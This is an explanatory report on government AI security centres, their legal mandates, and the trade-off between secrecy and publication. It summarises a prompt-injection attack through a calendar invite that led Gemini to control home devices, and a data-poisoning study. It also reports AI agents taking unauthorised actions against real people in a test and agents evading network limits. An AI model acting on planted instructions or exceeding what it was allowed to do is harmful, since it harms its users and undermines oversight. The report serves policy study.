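# Classified research and open publication in government AI security programmes

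## What AI security centres study and why secrecy is disputed

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their weights from attack, theft and manipulation, and studying the harm that people could do with a capable system. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. In recent years governments have set up centres for this work inside or beside their intelligence and cyber agencies. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military and intelligence networks, announced its AI Security Center in 2023. The NSA now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center, because since 2026 "Super Intelligence" has been the US administration's official name for all AI, including simple systems.

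The NSA says the centre's goal is to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, academia and other parts of government. Intelligence is difficult to combine with collaboration because it is useful largely when the other side does not know who has it. The centre must work with engineers and academics, most of whom are not allowed to see intelligence and many of whom build their careers on what they publish.

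### Four kinds of harm

When General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the centre, he said AI security is about "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong ...". Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, carried his remarks on its website.

Attackers can make an AI system do the wrong thing by planting instructions in text it reads, which specialists call prompt injection. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant in which researchers sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. They did not have to break into a computer. When the victim later asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini fetched the title from the calendar, and the instructions entered the conversation. The victim then typed a word of thanks, and Gemini opened the windows or switched on the boiler in the victim's home.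 A language model receives its user's requests and a stranger's text in the same form, and engineers have no fully reliable way to make it treat them differently.

A model can learn the wrong thing from its training data. Developers train large models on text gathered from the internet, where an attacker can plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger turns up. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which would make the job harder as datasets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports evidence against this assumption. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) on up to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, and 250 poisoned documents compromised the largest models about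 as well as the smallest, even though the largest had trained on far more clean data. Leading commercial models are much bigger than 13 billion parameters, so the result suggests a risk to them but does not measure it.

A model can repeat confidential records from its training data, but theft of its weights gives away far more. If an employee copies the weights of an unreleased model for a foreign intelligence service, the service can run the model on its own machines, train away the safeguards, and search for flaws that also affect the version on sale, and the company cannot get the copy back. The NSA set up its AI security centre after an internal study named the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a news report that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier quoted in *NSA AI Security Center*. A presidential memo of June 2026 told agencies to guard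 the most advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). In December the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI firms' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

Nakasone's definition fits misuse less well, because a misused system may work exactly as its makers intended. For example, a criminal might ask a capable model to find an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's network and write a program to exploit it. The danger comes from the user, since the model has not learned anything false or leaked anything. In its June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House accepted that advanced AI brings new national security considerations, and made it policy to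 harden both government and private computer systems. Misuse is hardest to control when a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, because the developer can no longer cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous.

Much of what a centre produces on these subjects needs no secrecy. In October 2026, for example, the NSA centre joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian US standards body, and other agencies in issuing public advice on how organisations should prepare for AI incidents. Disputes over secrecy arise with more specific findings, such as a working attack, a named target or a report on what a foreign service can already do.

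### Who may see what

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. American practice rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which has three levels, defined by the damage that officials could reasonably expect from a leak:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
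- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Officials may apply these marks only to certain subjects. Several bear directly on AI security, including intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security.

To read a classified document, a person must have been found eligible by an agency, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance, and must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a "need-to-know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. A university expert on data poisoning with a Top Secret clearance is therefore not allowed to read an NSA report on a foreign poisoning campaign merely out of professional interest.

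The same order requires agencies to establish that someone needs access before they begin the clearance procedure, so an outside scientist cannot get cleared first and then look for a useful problem. Someone inside must already know which outsider could help, and with what. The rule is a sensible way to limit leaks, but it is awkward for research because the person who could help is often someone nobody thought to ask.

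Anyone who summarises or extracts classified material must also carry its markings over into the new text, a step called derivative classification. A researcher who draws on a single classified report may therefore have to classify the resulting paper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* reports that officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify and about 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which a government-wide count is available. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, but the ratio is only rough, because the agencies' data were so poor that the government stopped reporting the totals.

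Controlled unclassified information (CUI) falls between secret and public. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as unclassified information that "requires safeguarding or dissemination controls" under law or government policy. A contractor's report on weaknesses in an AI tool that an agency has bought might well be CUI. People without clearances can work with CUI, which makes it attractive for joint projects, but they cannot simply post it online.

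The presidential order that created the CUI label gave it no bearing on whether an agency must release a record under disclosure law. In July 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for broad authority to withhold its own unclassified records, as CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that defends journalists' legal rights, the power would cover CUI that also counts as national security information, once the defense secretary determined in writing that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest. If Congress agreed, the public could have no right to see the results of research done entirely on unclassified defence material.

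### One agency, two jobs

The NSA is a signals intelligence agency, which means it collects intelligence from communications and other electronic signals. In a flyer for the public, the NSA (2019) said it has "two interconnected missions", one to gather information that adversaries wish to keep secret and the other to protect America's own information and systems. On the defensive side, Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that a policy President Trump signed in June 2026 made the NSA's director the national manager for national security systems, the networks that carry the government's most sensitive work.

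The practice of giving one agency both defensive and offensive work is older than computers. When Britain founded the Government Code and Cypher School in 1919, the school's public task was to advise government departments on the security of their codes. A secret clause, which Stripp describes in *Bletchley Park*, also told it to study foreign powers' codes, which meant breaking them. The school became today's GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The pairing made sense because people who break codes for a living are best able to judge whether a code is safe.

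Combining offensive and defensive work in one agency creates a conflict because friends and targets use the same products. The NSA's offensive and defensive arms worked separately from its founding in 1952, and New America's *Which Cyber Side Are You On?*, written as the agency moved to merge them, explains why the separation mattered. If the defenders found a flaw in an American company's software, the company would want to know so it could fix it. But foreign governments bought that software too, and the offensive arm could use the flaw to get into their networks if it stayed secret.

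The agencies themselves describe the problem in much the same way. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the CSE, acknowledges that a vulnerability that puts Canadian networks at risk may also help the agency gather intelligence or conduct foreign cyber operations. IPCO, the British body that oversees the use of surveillance powers, makes the same point about GCHQ in *The Equities Process*. GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has said publicly that it and GCHQ do not disclose every flaw they find. All three countries have an equities process, a procedure for deciding case by case whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

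AI fits this pattern closely. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a prompt that makes a popular AI assistant forward its user's documents to a stranger. American government departments and firms use the assistant, and so does a foreign ministry that the NSA wants to spy on. The agency can either warn the manufacturer or use the flaw to spy. It cannot do both for long, because once the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the prompt stops working on every user, including the foreign ministry.

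The NCSC has argued against separating intelligence work from defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, it says that a separate intelligence community would still hunt for flaws, and that defenders would then see fewer of them and have less say in what happened next. The NCSC is an interested party, but its argument is a serious one. It does not help an outside researcher who is deciding whether to give such an agency a finding and cannot check whether the intelligence or the defensive side will use it.

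### The two cases

The basic argument for secrecy is that attackers can use published research faster than defenders can respond to it. Hostile intelligence services and criminal groups can read a working attack the day it is published, while the people who run the vulnerable systems must still hear of it, develop a fix and install it. Fixing an AI system can be slow. A company that discovers a backdoor in a model may have to retrain part or all of it, and the company cannot update copies that others have already downloaded.

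Publishing a finding can also expose its source. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service has planted poisoned pages on certain websites. If the agency publishes the list, AI companies can drop those pages from their training data. But the foreign service can also ask how the Americans got the list, and change its codes or start looking for an informant. The United States then loses all later intelligence from the same source. When President Trump said that an official could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, that careless releases could ruin cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and get people killed.

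Those who argue for openness answer that people can trust a system once it has withstood attacks by people who did not build it. A developer's own testers look where they expect weaknesses and can miss others. Researchers used a calendar entry to attack Gemini successfully when it was already a commercial product from one of the best-resourced companies in the world. If only cleared staff may examine a system or read about successful attacks on it, nobody else can check whether it is safe.

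Most of the relevant expertise is also outside government. The NSA acknowledged this in its December statement, which credited the AI companies with building "the most consequential technology of this era". A centre that classifies its problems cuts itself off from the people most likely to solve them, and from anyone who could point out that a solution already exists.

The adversary is probably also working on the same things. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is closing the capability gap with the United States. A rival with comparable models can run comparable tests. If it finds the same flaw, secrecy will mostly have kept the knowledge from defenders.

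These arguments conflict less often than their advocates suggest, because they are strongest for different kinds of knowledge. Disclosure can endanger a source even if the adversary already knows the technique, because the adversary still learns that someone was listening. That danger is no reason to hide a flaw that a centre's own staff found by testing a commercial product, where there is no informant or intercept to protect. Attackers learned from the publication of the poisoning result that a few hundred documents might be enough, but developers also learned that a defence they had counted on did not exist. Publication seems right in that case, because no secret source was involved and developers could hardly have prepared for a threat they believed to be impractical. The hard cases are potent attacks that nobody can yet fix and that rivals might find within weeks or only after years.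 People who agree on all the principles above can still disagree about these cases because they make different estimates, such as how soon rivals will find the attack.

The NSA's recent dealings with AI companies over encryption are currently in dispute. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened them to "a secret regulatory regime"; the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology".

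Setting up and running a centre involves a series of choices, in rough order. A government first writes the mandate and chooses a spy agency, a civilian institute or a university partnership as the host. Officials then need to estimate whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, so they can decide what to classify and on what terms outside researchers get access and publish. Once the work begins, the centre must decide how to test commercial models using classified knowledge, and whether to disclose each flaw it finds or keep it secret. The state may also want to restrain research that it neither funds nor owns, as the US government tried to do with cryptography from the 1970s and as the NSA is now accused of doing with AI companies. Eventually, the state must decide how much of what it has kept secret to release and when, a problem that nuclear physicists and biologists faced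 long before AI security centres existed.

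## Writing the mandate of a centre inside a spy agency

General Nakasone announced the NSA's AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington, and Congress gave it a legal mandate about fifteen months later. The NSA had just finished a study of AI that Congress had asked for, and Nakasone said one of its key findings was a need for AI security, according to DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center*. The new centre was to bring together the agency's existing work on AI security, as Clark reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (2023).

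Nakasone said the centre would use foreign intelligence to help develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, and would help companies understand who was trying to steal their work. It would work with industry, universities, the national laboratories, other intelligence agencies and some foreign partners. It would mainly benefit the owners of national security systems and the defence industrial base, meaning the companies that supply the armed forces. The NSA was already responsible for helping both groups with security, and he gave that as a reason for putting the centre there.

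### Outside the gates

Nakasone placed the centre inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence companies on their security. DefenseScoop described the Collaboration Center as an unclassified facility outside the agency's gates. This makes it easier to work with outsiders. For example, a doctoral student who studies data poisoning can visit and show NSA staff a working attack. Inside the gates, the same visit would probably need escorts and paperwork before anyone knew whether it was worthwhile.

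The location does less to help NSA analysts share information with uncleared visitors than the reverse, because clearance rules still apply in an unclassified room. An analyst can speak in general terms or ask colleagues to remove the sensitive details from a report, but removing them takes time, and they may include what the visitor needed.

Congress later wrote the Collaboration Center into law as the host, but the law does not require the premises to stay unclassified or to admit uncleared people. The centre's public page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, now lists the location as the Collaboration Center "within NSA-Washington facilities". A drafter who wants outsiders to have access would do better to require it than to name a host office.

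### Section 6504, clause by clause

Each year Congress sets defence policy in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and it often attaches the annual bill for the intelligence agencies to that act. The NSA centre's mandate is section 6504 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. AGORA, an online database of AI laws, carries the text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*.

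The centre had already existed for more than a year when Congress gave the NSA's director 90 days to establish it. The order still mattered because a director can close an office that exists only by a director's decision, but must keep a statutory centre open for as long as the statute requires.

The section opens by defining "counter-artificial intelligence", or counter-AI. The term covers techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or for learning how to manipulate the system, "in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an "adjacent system". These three standard computer security terms refer to whether secrets stay secret, whether data and behaviour stay as the owner intended, and whether the system keeps running. Including adjacent systems is useful because an attack on a model often does its damage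 elsewhere, as the calendar attack on Gemini did.

Read literally, the definition covers learning how to manipulate a system but not the manipulation itself, although nobody is likely to write security advice that leaves out manipulation. The literal wording also describes the work of security researchers, who probe models to learn how an attacker could manipulate them. Only the purpose, subversion, distinguishes a spy from a researcher. This is harmless while the term only determines what the centre gives advice about. If a later Congress used the definition for a criminal offence or an export rule, it would need to add explicit protection for research.

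Most misuse falls outside the definition, since a criminal can misuse a model without subverting it.

Congress then gave the centre two named functions:

- developing guidance to prevent or mitigate counter-AI techniques;
- promoting secure ways of adopting AI among managers of national security systems and in the defence industrial base.

The mandate does not specify an audience for the guidance, and it limits the promotion work to a narrow audience that excludes hospitals, banks, universities and the public. A final item allows "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate". Congress did not limit the subject of these functions, and section 6504 does not require the director to tell anyone about them.

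The last clause lets the director close the centre, but no earlier than December 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons, including the centre's effectiveness, its priority and what else the agency could do with the resources. For a closure in December 2027, the report would be due by about June 2027.

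The 2024 text neither requires the centre to do research nor mentions publication. Some research is implied, since sound advice about an attack depends on studying it. But a director could comply fully with the law by producing only advice and sending it only to cleared readers.

### The 2025 amendment

The following year, Congress changed this a little through section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on 18 December 2025 and amended section 6504 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). The section seems to follow two earlier proposals. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a bill to make the centre write a "playbook" for protecting American AI systems against risks such as stolen weights and disloyal insiders, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. A fiscal 2026 intelligence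 bill also had a section titled "AI security playbook".

The amendment gave the centre a third named function, developing guidance on how to defend AI against theft by hostile states. For this guidance, the director must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI and points in the supply chain where access would help a rival. That comes close to ordering research, because somebody has to find the vulnerabilities. The amendment also made clear that the centre's mandate covers ordinary theft. It had been unclear whether such theft counted as counter-AI, because a spy can copy model weights from a badly protected server without knowing anything about how the model behaves.

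The director is now also allowed to work with research bodies and companies on a voluntary basis and to supply them with computing resources, but no researcher can demand either.

The amendment's requirement to publish is weaker than it first appears. The director "shall publish" the guidance on theft, but the purpose is to share it with agencies, researchers and companies "as determined appropriate by the Director, at unclassified or classified levels". A Top Secret paper for a dozen cleared readers would apparently satisfy this wording, even though publishing ordinarily means making something public. The duty has no deadline and does not cover the centre's other work.

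### The test-bed Congress left out

From the start, the Senate Intelligence Committee had wanted the centre to have a research role as well as issue guidance. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) covers the bill that would have created this role, and AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) gives the wording. The first function listed was to provide a research test-bed, a secured computing environment where researchers from companies and universities could study AI models at subsidised cost. They could work on companies' proprietary models if the companies agreed, and the NSA could limit what they published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

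Section 505 also let the director offer companies contractual incentives to provide their models and required the centre to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

None of this reached the final law. The law kept the definition of counter-AI, the two guidance and promotion functions, and the catch-all. Within six months, the planned centre had lost its research facility, and a new clause allowed the NSA to shut the centre down.

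Congress gave no reason in the statute. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the committee's new attempt at a test-bed in one sentence, which does not explain why the old one failed. The expense of subsidised computing is a plausible reason. Another is that AI companies may not have wanted their models in a facility run by a spy agency, even on voluntary terms. The reason matters because Congress could solve a funding problem with a bigger budget, but might need to find a different host if companies distrusted the agency.

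Section 704 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would restore the test-bed and extend it to testing models before their release. It keeps the 2024 rule on researchers' publications but drops both the contractual incentives and the duty to coordinate with NIST. To attract companies, the director would instead share guidance based on the tests, covering threats to the companies' models and ways that foreign actors might use them for hacking, weapons or surveillance.

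Section 704 looks like a hasty copy of the 2024 draft. It directs the NSA to use computing resources from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also doesn't fully account for the 2025 amendment. If Congress passed it unchanged, section 6504 would have two paragraphs numbered (4), and the duty to publish guidance on theft would refer by mistake to the paragraph on the test-bed. Officials could probably work around these avoidable errors, but the mistaken reference affects the only duty to publish that Congress has given the centre.

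In section 701 of the same bill, the committee proposed a much more secretive three-year pilot scheme, in which the centre would share intelligence with AI developers and operators that serve the military or the intelligence agencies. Participants would need permission to pass the intelligence to anyone outside the scheme and the intelligence agencies, and the public would have no right to see the information companies gave in return.

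Each proposal makes sense by itself. A company that foreign spies are trying to steal from needs a private warning. But the two schemes could conflict, because one office would run both. Suppose a university researcher on the test-bed finds a flaw, and the centre's staff already know from intelligence that a foreign service is using it. The researcher would want to publish, while the staff would worry about exposing their source and might be unable to explain their concern.

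The bill has since followed the same route as its 2024 predecessor. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved it by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026 (Office of Senator Warner, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026) and filed its written report on 5 August (LegiScan, *US SB4615*, 2026). The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July (Vance, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, 2026).

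Negotiators then added an intelligence act as Division F of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

The Senate committee's support did not guarantee the test-bed a place in that division, just as it had not in 2024. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* that negotiators dropped provisions on closer intelligence sharing with Israel, a subject S. 4615 had also covered in one section. The test-bed was still not law when the story appeared on 9 December.

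### What the centre has published

The centre issued its first unclassified guidance, on "deploying secure and resilient AI systems", in 2024, according to Federal News Network's *here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024). The joint guidance issued in October 2026 by agencies including NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency contains ten practices for handling what the agencies call control incidents. In these incidents, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) does something with significant real-world effects that its user did not intend. The NSA's announcement gave the examples of agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into systems through flaws they have discovered. The practices are meant to help organisations prepare for, detect, contain and recover from such incidents.

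This is some distance from the mandate's original subject, because counter-AI involves someone trying to subvert a system and a control incident need not. The work fits more naturally under secure adoption or the director's "other functions". Its audience is also wider than the one Congress named, since the NSA urged all organisations that use AI to follow the advice.

The October announcement used the centre's new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center. Two months earlier, the Senate committee's report had still called it the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the name also used in section 6504. The purpose seems unchanged, since the centre's page still defines its subject in Nakasone's words from 2023. The main effect is that anyone looking for the centre's work must now search under both names.

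The page sets out the centre's aims, which include detecting and countering vulnerabilities, and has a section for industry, national laboratories and universities that want to become partners. It does not list research papers, give test results for named models, or offer datasets or tools that other researchers could use. It also does not give the number of flaws the centre has found and reported to manufacturers. An outsider cannot tell from the page whether the centre does such work and classifies it, publishes it under the name of another part of the NSA, or does not do it at all.

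The gap matters because advice is hard to check. A company advised to restrict an agent's network access can do so, but it cannot see which experiments support the recommendation or how much protection it provides. Nakasone's original list included evaluation methodology. If the centre published a method for testing models, other laboratories could try it and tell the NSA where it failed.

### What a drafter has to decide

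Guidance is the easiest work for a spy agency to publish, because it can be useful without revealing its sources. Research is more likely to produce a working attack or a sensitive detail that the agency will want to classify. This is a reasonable argument for leaving research out of the mandate and giving it to another institution. But a government that wants its centre to do research with outsiders should say so in the statute. Officials tend to protect the duties the law requires when money is short, and a university would be unwise to plan a five-year project around research that the next director could drop.

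The case for an open-ended function is that drafters cannot foresee everything. Congress did not mention control incidents in 2024, but two years later they were the subject of joint government guidance. However, such a function can also take an agency into work that legislators never discussed. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing of commercial models. DiMolfetta (2026) also reported, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency did not say whether it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA has other legal powers, so the testing and any such request may not depend on section 6504, but nobody could have predicted either from reading it. A sensible compromise would be to keep the open-ended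 function and require the director to notify the intelligence committees of each new use.

A mandate that doesn't mention publication favours secrecy in an agency like the NSA, because officials may be blamed for approving a paper that helps an adversary but rarely have to explain what the public lost when they block one. The 2025 amendment is evidence that including the word "publish" in a mandate is not enough to correct this.

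The Senate committee has used better wording elsewhere. Under S. 4615, the final report on the intelligence-sharing pilot must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The bill does not require the NSA to release the report. In its August report, the committee directed that the public receive the unclassified version of a report on foreign cybercrime. A drafter could combine these rules for an AI security centre and list what the public version must contain, so that the agency could not comply by publishing only generalities.

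The last choice is whether the centre should have a closing date. Under section 6504, the centre continues until a director closes it, and the section requires an account of its effectiveness only when a director wants to close it. The pilot in S. 4615 would instead end after three years, and the director would have to report beforehand on whether it had worked and whether Congress should extend it.

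A fixed end date forces someone to judge the centre's results, but it may also drive away the people the centre needs. A doctoral student will hesitate to base a thesis on a test-bed that could close in the third year. Congress could instead set no end date and require a public report every two years. The report would cover effectiveness, priority and resources, which a director must now address only in order to close the centre.

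## Choosing between a spy agency, a civilian institute and a university partnership

Congress put its AI security centre inside the NSA, but the United States also has a civilian AI testing centre at NIST, its standards body. Outside its spy agencies, Britain has the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership in which universities and companies work with GCHQ, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian research team inside government. The choice of host largely determines who can work there, who must pass vetting, who controls the results and how much the public sees.

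Control over research is simple in a spy agency. The agency employs the researchers, requires them to hold clearances, owns their work and decides whether to release it. Outsiders may dislike this arrangement, but they know which organisation to ask about the research.

### Britain's partnership

Pat McFadden, then a senior cabinet minister, announced LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024. He said in the launch statement that the laboratory would gather experts from industry, universities and government to "assess the impact of AI on our national security" (LASR, 2024). The government provided £8.22 million from its Integrated Security Fund, which several departments share. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the Foreign Office led the programme and that departments had developed the idea jointly (Parallel Parliament, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*,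 2024).

GCHQ and its defensive arm, the NCSC, are both partners, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* makes clear. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* divides the work roughly as follows:

- Oxford does fundamental and applied research, trains new researchers and advises on policy.
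- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, does research for LASR's national security aims and brings in other universities.
- Queen's University Belfast helps companies and academics develop and demonstrate security technology together.
- Plexal, a London innovation company, handles relations with industry, from start-ups to large firms.
- Government works with commercial partners to turn findings into tools that have both civilian and military uses.

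The last item covers GCHQ, the NCSC and the ministries together, so an outsider cannot tell from it which of them sets the research questions or sees the results first. GCHQ's involvement is more than nominal, since its director joined a LASR discussion with industry at a large security conference in San Francisco (Plexal, *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential*, 2025).

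Oxford planned to start with ten doctoral students across its departments of computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics. Its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) would study AI supply chains and how well countries have prepared for attacks. The centre has since drafted a measure that governments can use to find gaps in their own AI security. This work is part of a wider programme with the UK government, which GCSCC's *AI Cybersecurity* describes.

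By May 2025, LASR had funded the ten Oxford students, nine researchers at the Turing Institute and work at eight universities, according to the UK government's *Cyber sector is target for growth as Government supports businesses*. The government then added £7 million, nearly doubling the original budget. It also announced that Cisco, the American networking company, would work with LASR and particularly with the NCSC. Cisco would help run technical challenges around the country and build a demonstrator in the north-west of England to showcase the research.

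That summer, Plexal and Cisco invited small companies to a ten-week programme on securing AI agents and the systems they depend on. The companies would get money, mentoring and tools, and Cisco also promised a secure testbed and desks at LASR's London hub. The programme helps research reach the market, but it gives LASR another reason to keep findings private. A start-up that discovers how to stop an attack may want to sell the defence before explaining it to competitors. Plexal's invitation did not specify who would own what the companies built, but their contracts presumably did.

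### Vetting people the state does not employ

LASR, a university partnership, only partly avoids the problem of security clearances. In June 2026, The Alan Turing Institute advertised for a researcher in its Offensive Security Unit, which belongs to LASR. The unit designs and tests new ways of using AI in cyberattacks, so that defenders can learn about them before criminals or foreign states use them. The post was a two-year contract with the institute, paying £45,505 to £51,465 a year.

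The researcher also had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, the British clearance for people who regularly handle Top Secret material. Applicants had to give their current nationality, nationality at birth, town of birth and details of any time spent abroad in the past ten years. The government's "Defence and Security Partners" would check the successful candidate before the appointment. The institute warned that its partners' restrictions could rule people out because of a previous nationality, foreign connections or place of birth.

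The Turing Institute pays the salary, but the state has a large say in who gets the job. Some vetting is hard to avoid in a unit that works closely with government on new methods of attack. But a British citizen born abroad might be allowed to teach the same subject at a university and still be unable to join the unit. AI research depends heavily on people who have moved between countries, so the rule probably excludes many good candidates.

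Even some administrators need clearance. The University of Oxford's *LASR Operations Manager* (2025) advertised a job managing the programme's finances, contracts, planning and relations with its funder. The manager would need SC clearance, and later the higher DV clearance. Oxford's announcement of its doctoral places, however, described fundamental and applied research and did not mention clearance. LASR therefore appears to combine fairly open university research with a more secret core, some of which the university's manager needs to access.

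### Who decides what LASR publishes

LASR does not set out a publication policy on its main public pages. It says that objectives and "agreed safeguards" shape each partnership, without explaining what the safeguards are. The contracts may contain clear rules, but a student choosing between a LASR place and an ordinary doctorate cannot read them in advance.

LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* describes three areas of work: AI agents, the supply chain for AI models, and the computers and networks that AI runs on. It outlines subjects more than it reports results. LASR also presented projects at side events during an Oxford conference in autumn 2025, according to the GCSCC. Researchers may well have published LASR-funded work under their own names and those of their universities, so the laboratory's website is a poor measure of how much has been published. But if nobody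 collects the papers in one place, it is hard to judge what the public has gained from more than £15 million.

The Turing Institute's advertisement gives some idea of what the more secret part produces. It listed experimental designs, prototypes, evaluations, technical reports, demonstrations and briefings for government, but not journal articles or conference papers. Yet it asked applicants for a record of research output, which could include publications. Someone who spends two years writing secret briefings could find it harder to get their next academic job.

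The lack of a public rule would matter most in a dispute. Suppose an Oxford student finds a way to plant a backdoor in a widely used open-weight model that takes few resources. The student and supervisor want to submit a paper. A Turing researcher with DV clearance knows that a hostile group is trying something similar, the NCSC wants time to warn users, and GCHQ would prefer to keep the method secret. A company in the partnership has started to build a product around the fix. Each has a legitimate interest, and LASR's public description doesn't settle whose view prevails. In practice, the student might give way to whichever partner controls the funding, even if that partner has no legal right to stop the paper.

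Universities do not have a consistent procedure of their own to fall back on. A security research centre at the Turing Institute found that they understand the risks of AI research differently and called for standardised risk reviews before publication, according to Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security*. A standard review would at least show researchers what to expect, but it would also have to name the person who makes the final decision. Otherwise, the partners would have the same argument during the review.

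Partnerships can be more open about their performance without revealing research secrets. Queen's University Belfast also runs the Cyber-AI Hub, a separate programme funded by Britain's science ministry, DSIT. When the hub began in 2023, the ministry hired an outside firm to evaluate it, and interim findings appeared in *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2026). LASR could commission a similar review of how many students it trained, how many papers they published and how often a partner asked to delay publication.

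### Britain's civilian institute

AISI is part of DSIT and began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It employs its researchers directly, and its *Our Research Agenda* describes it as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on voluntary arrangements, including collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI and research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

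The institute is civilian but works closely with intelligence and defence bodies. It names the NCSC, LASR, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and "the national security community" as partners. To study cyberattacks, for example, AISI staff first work with security experts in government to identify ways AI could cause serious harm. They then work out which abilities a model would need in each case and build tests for them. They report their findings to ministers, national security partners and companies.

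AISI's publication record is much easier to inspect than LASR's. It published about forty posts between February and October 2026, covering research results, tools, agreements and problems with its own work. In 2024 it released Inspect, its software for testing language models, for anyone to use. AISI, Anthropic and the Turing Institute jointly produced the study showing that about 250 documents could poison a model. In February 2026 AISI even announced an automated attack that gets past the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems.

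AISI has also published bad news about itself. When AI agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, it released an incident report and later published an investigation and an account of changes to its security. A spy agency would have had stronger grounds for keeping such an incident secret, since a report would reveal how the agency tests models.

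AISI said in its May 2025 research agenda that its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and aims. It left out the details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that could help people do good or harm. Even so, in October 2026 AISI published two studies on biological AI models. One tested whether removing dangerous material from training data is an effective safeguard, and the other tested whether AI agents could rebuild biological tools from limited published information. This suggests that AISI judges individual findings rather than permanently closing whole subjects. That approach is sensible, but outsiders still cannot know how much AISI withholds.

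AISI and the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, have also published together on how to report flaws in AI safeguards and how defenders can use advanced AI. The NCSC can evidently take part in open research when a civilian partner provides a place to publish it.

### A statute for the centre at NIST

The American counterpart at NIST started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its name again in 2026. Unlike the NSA centre, it has no founding statute, so officials can rename or redirect it without Congress's approval. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (22 June 2026), a replacement text for an earlier bill, would give it a statute and name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

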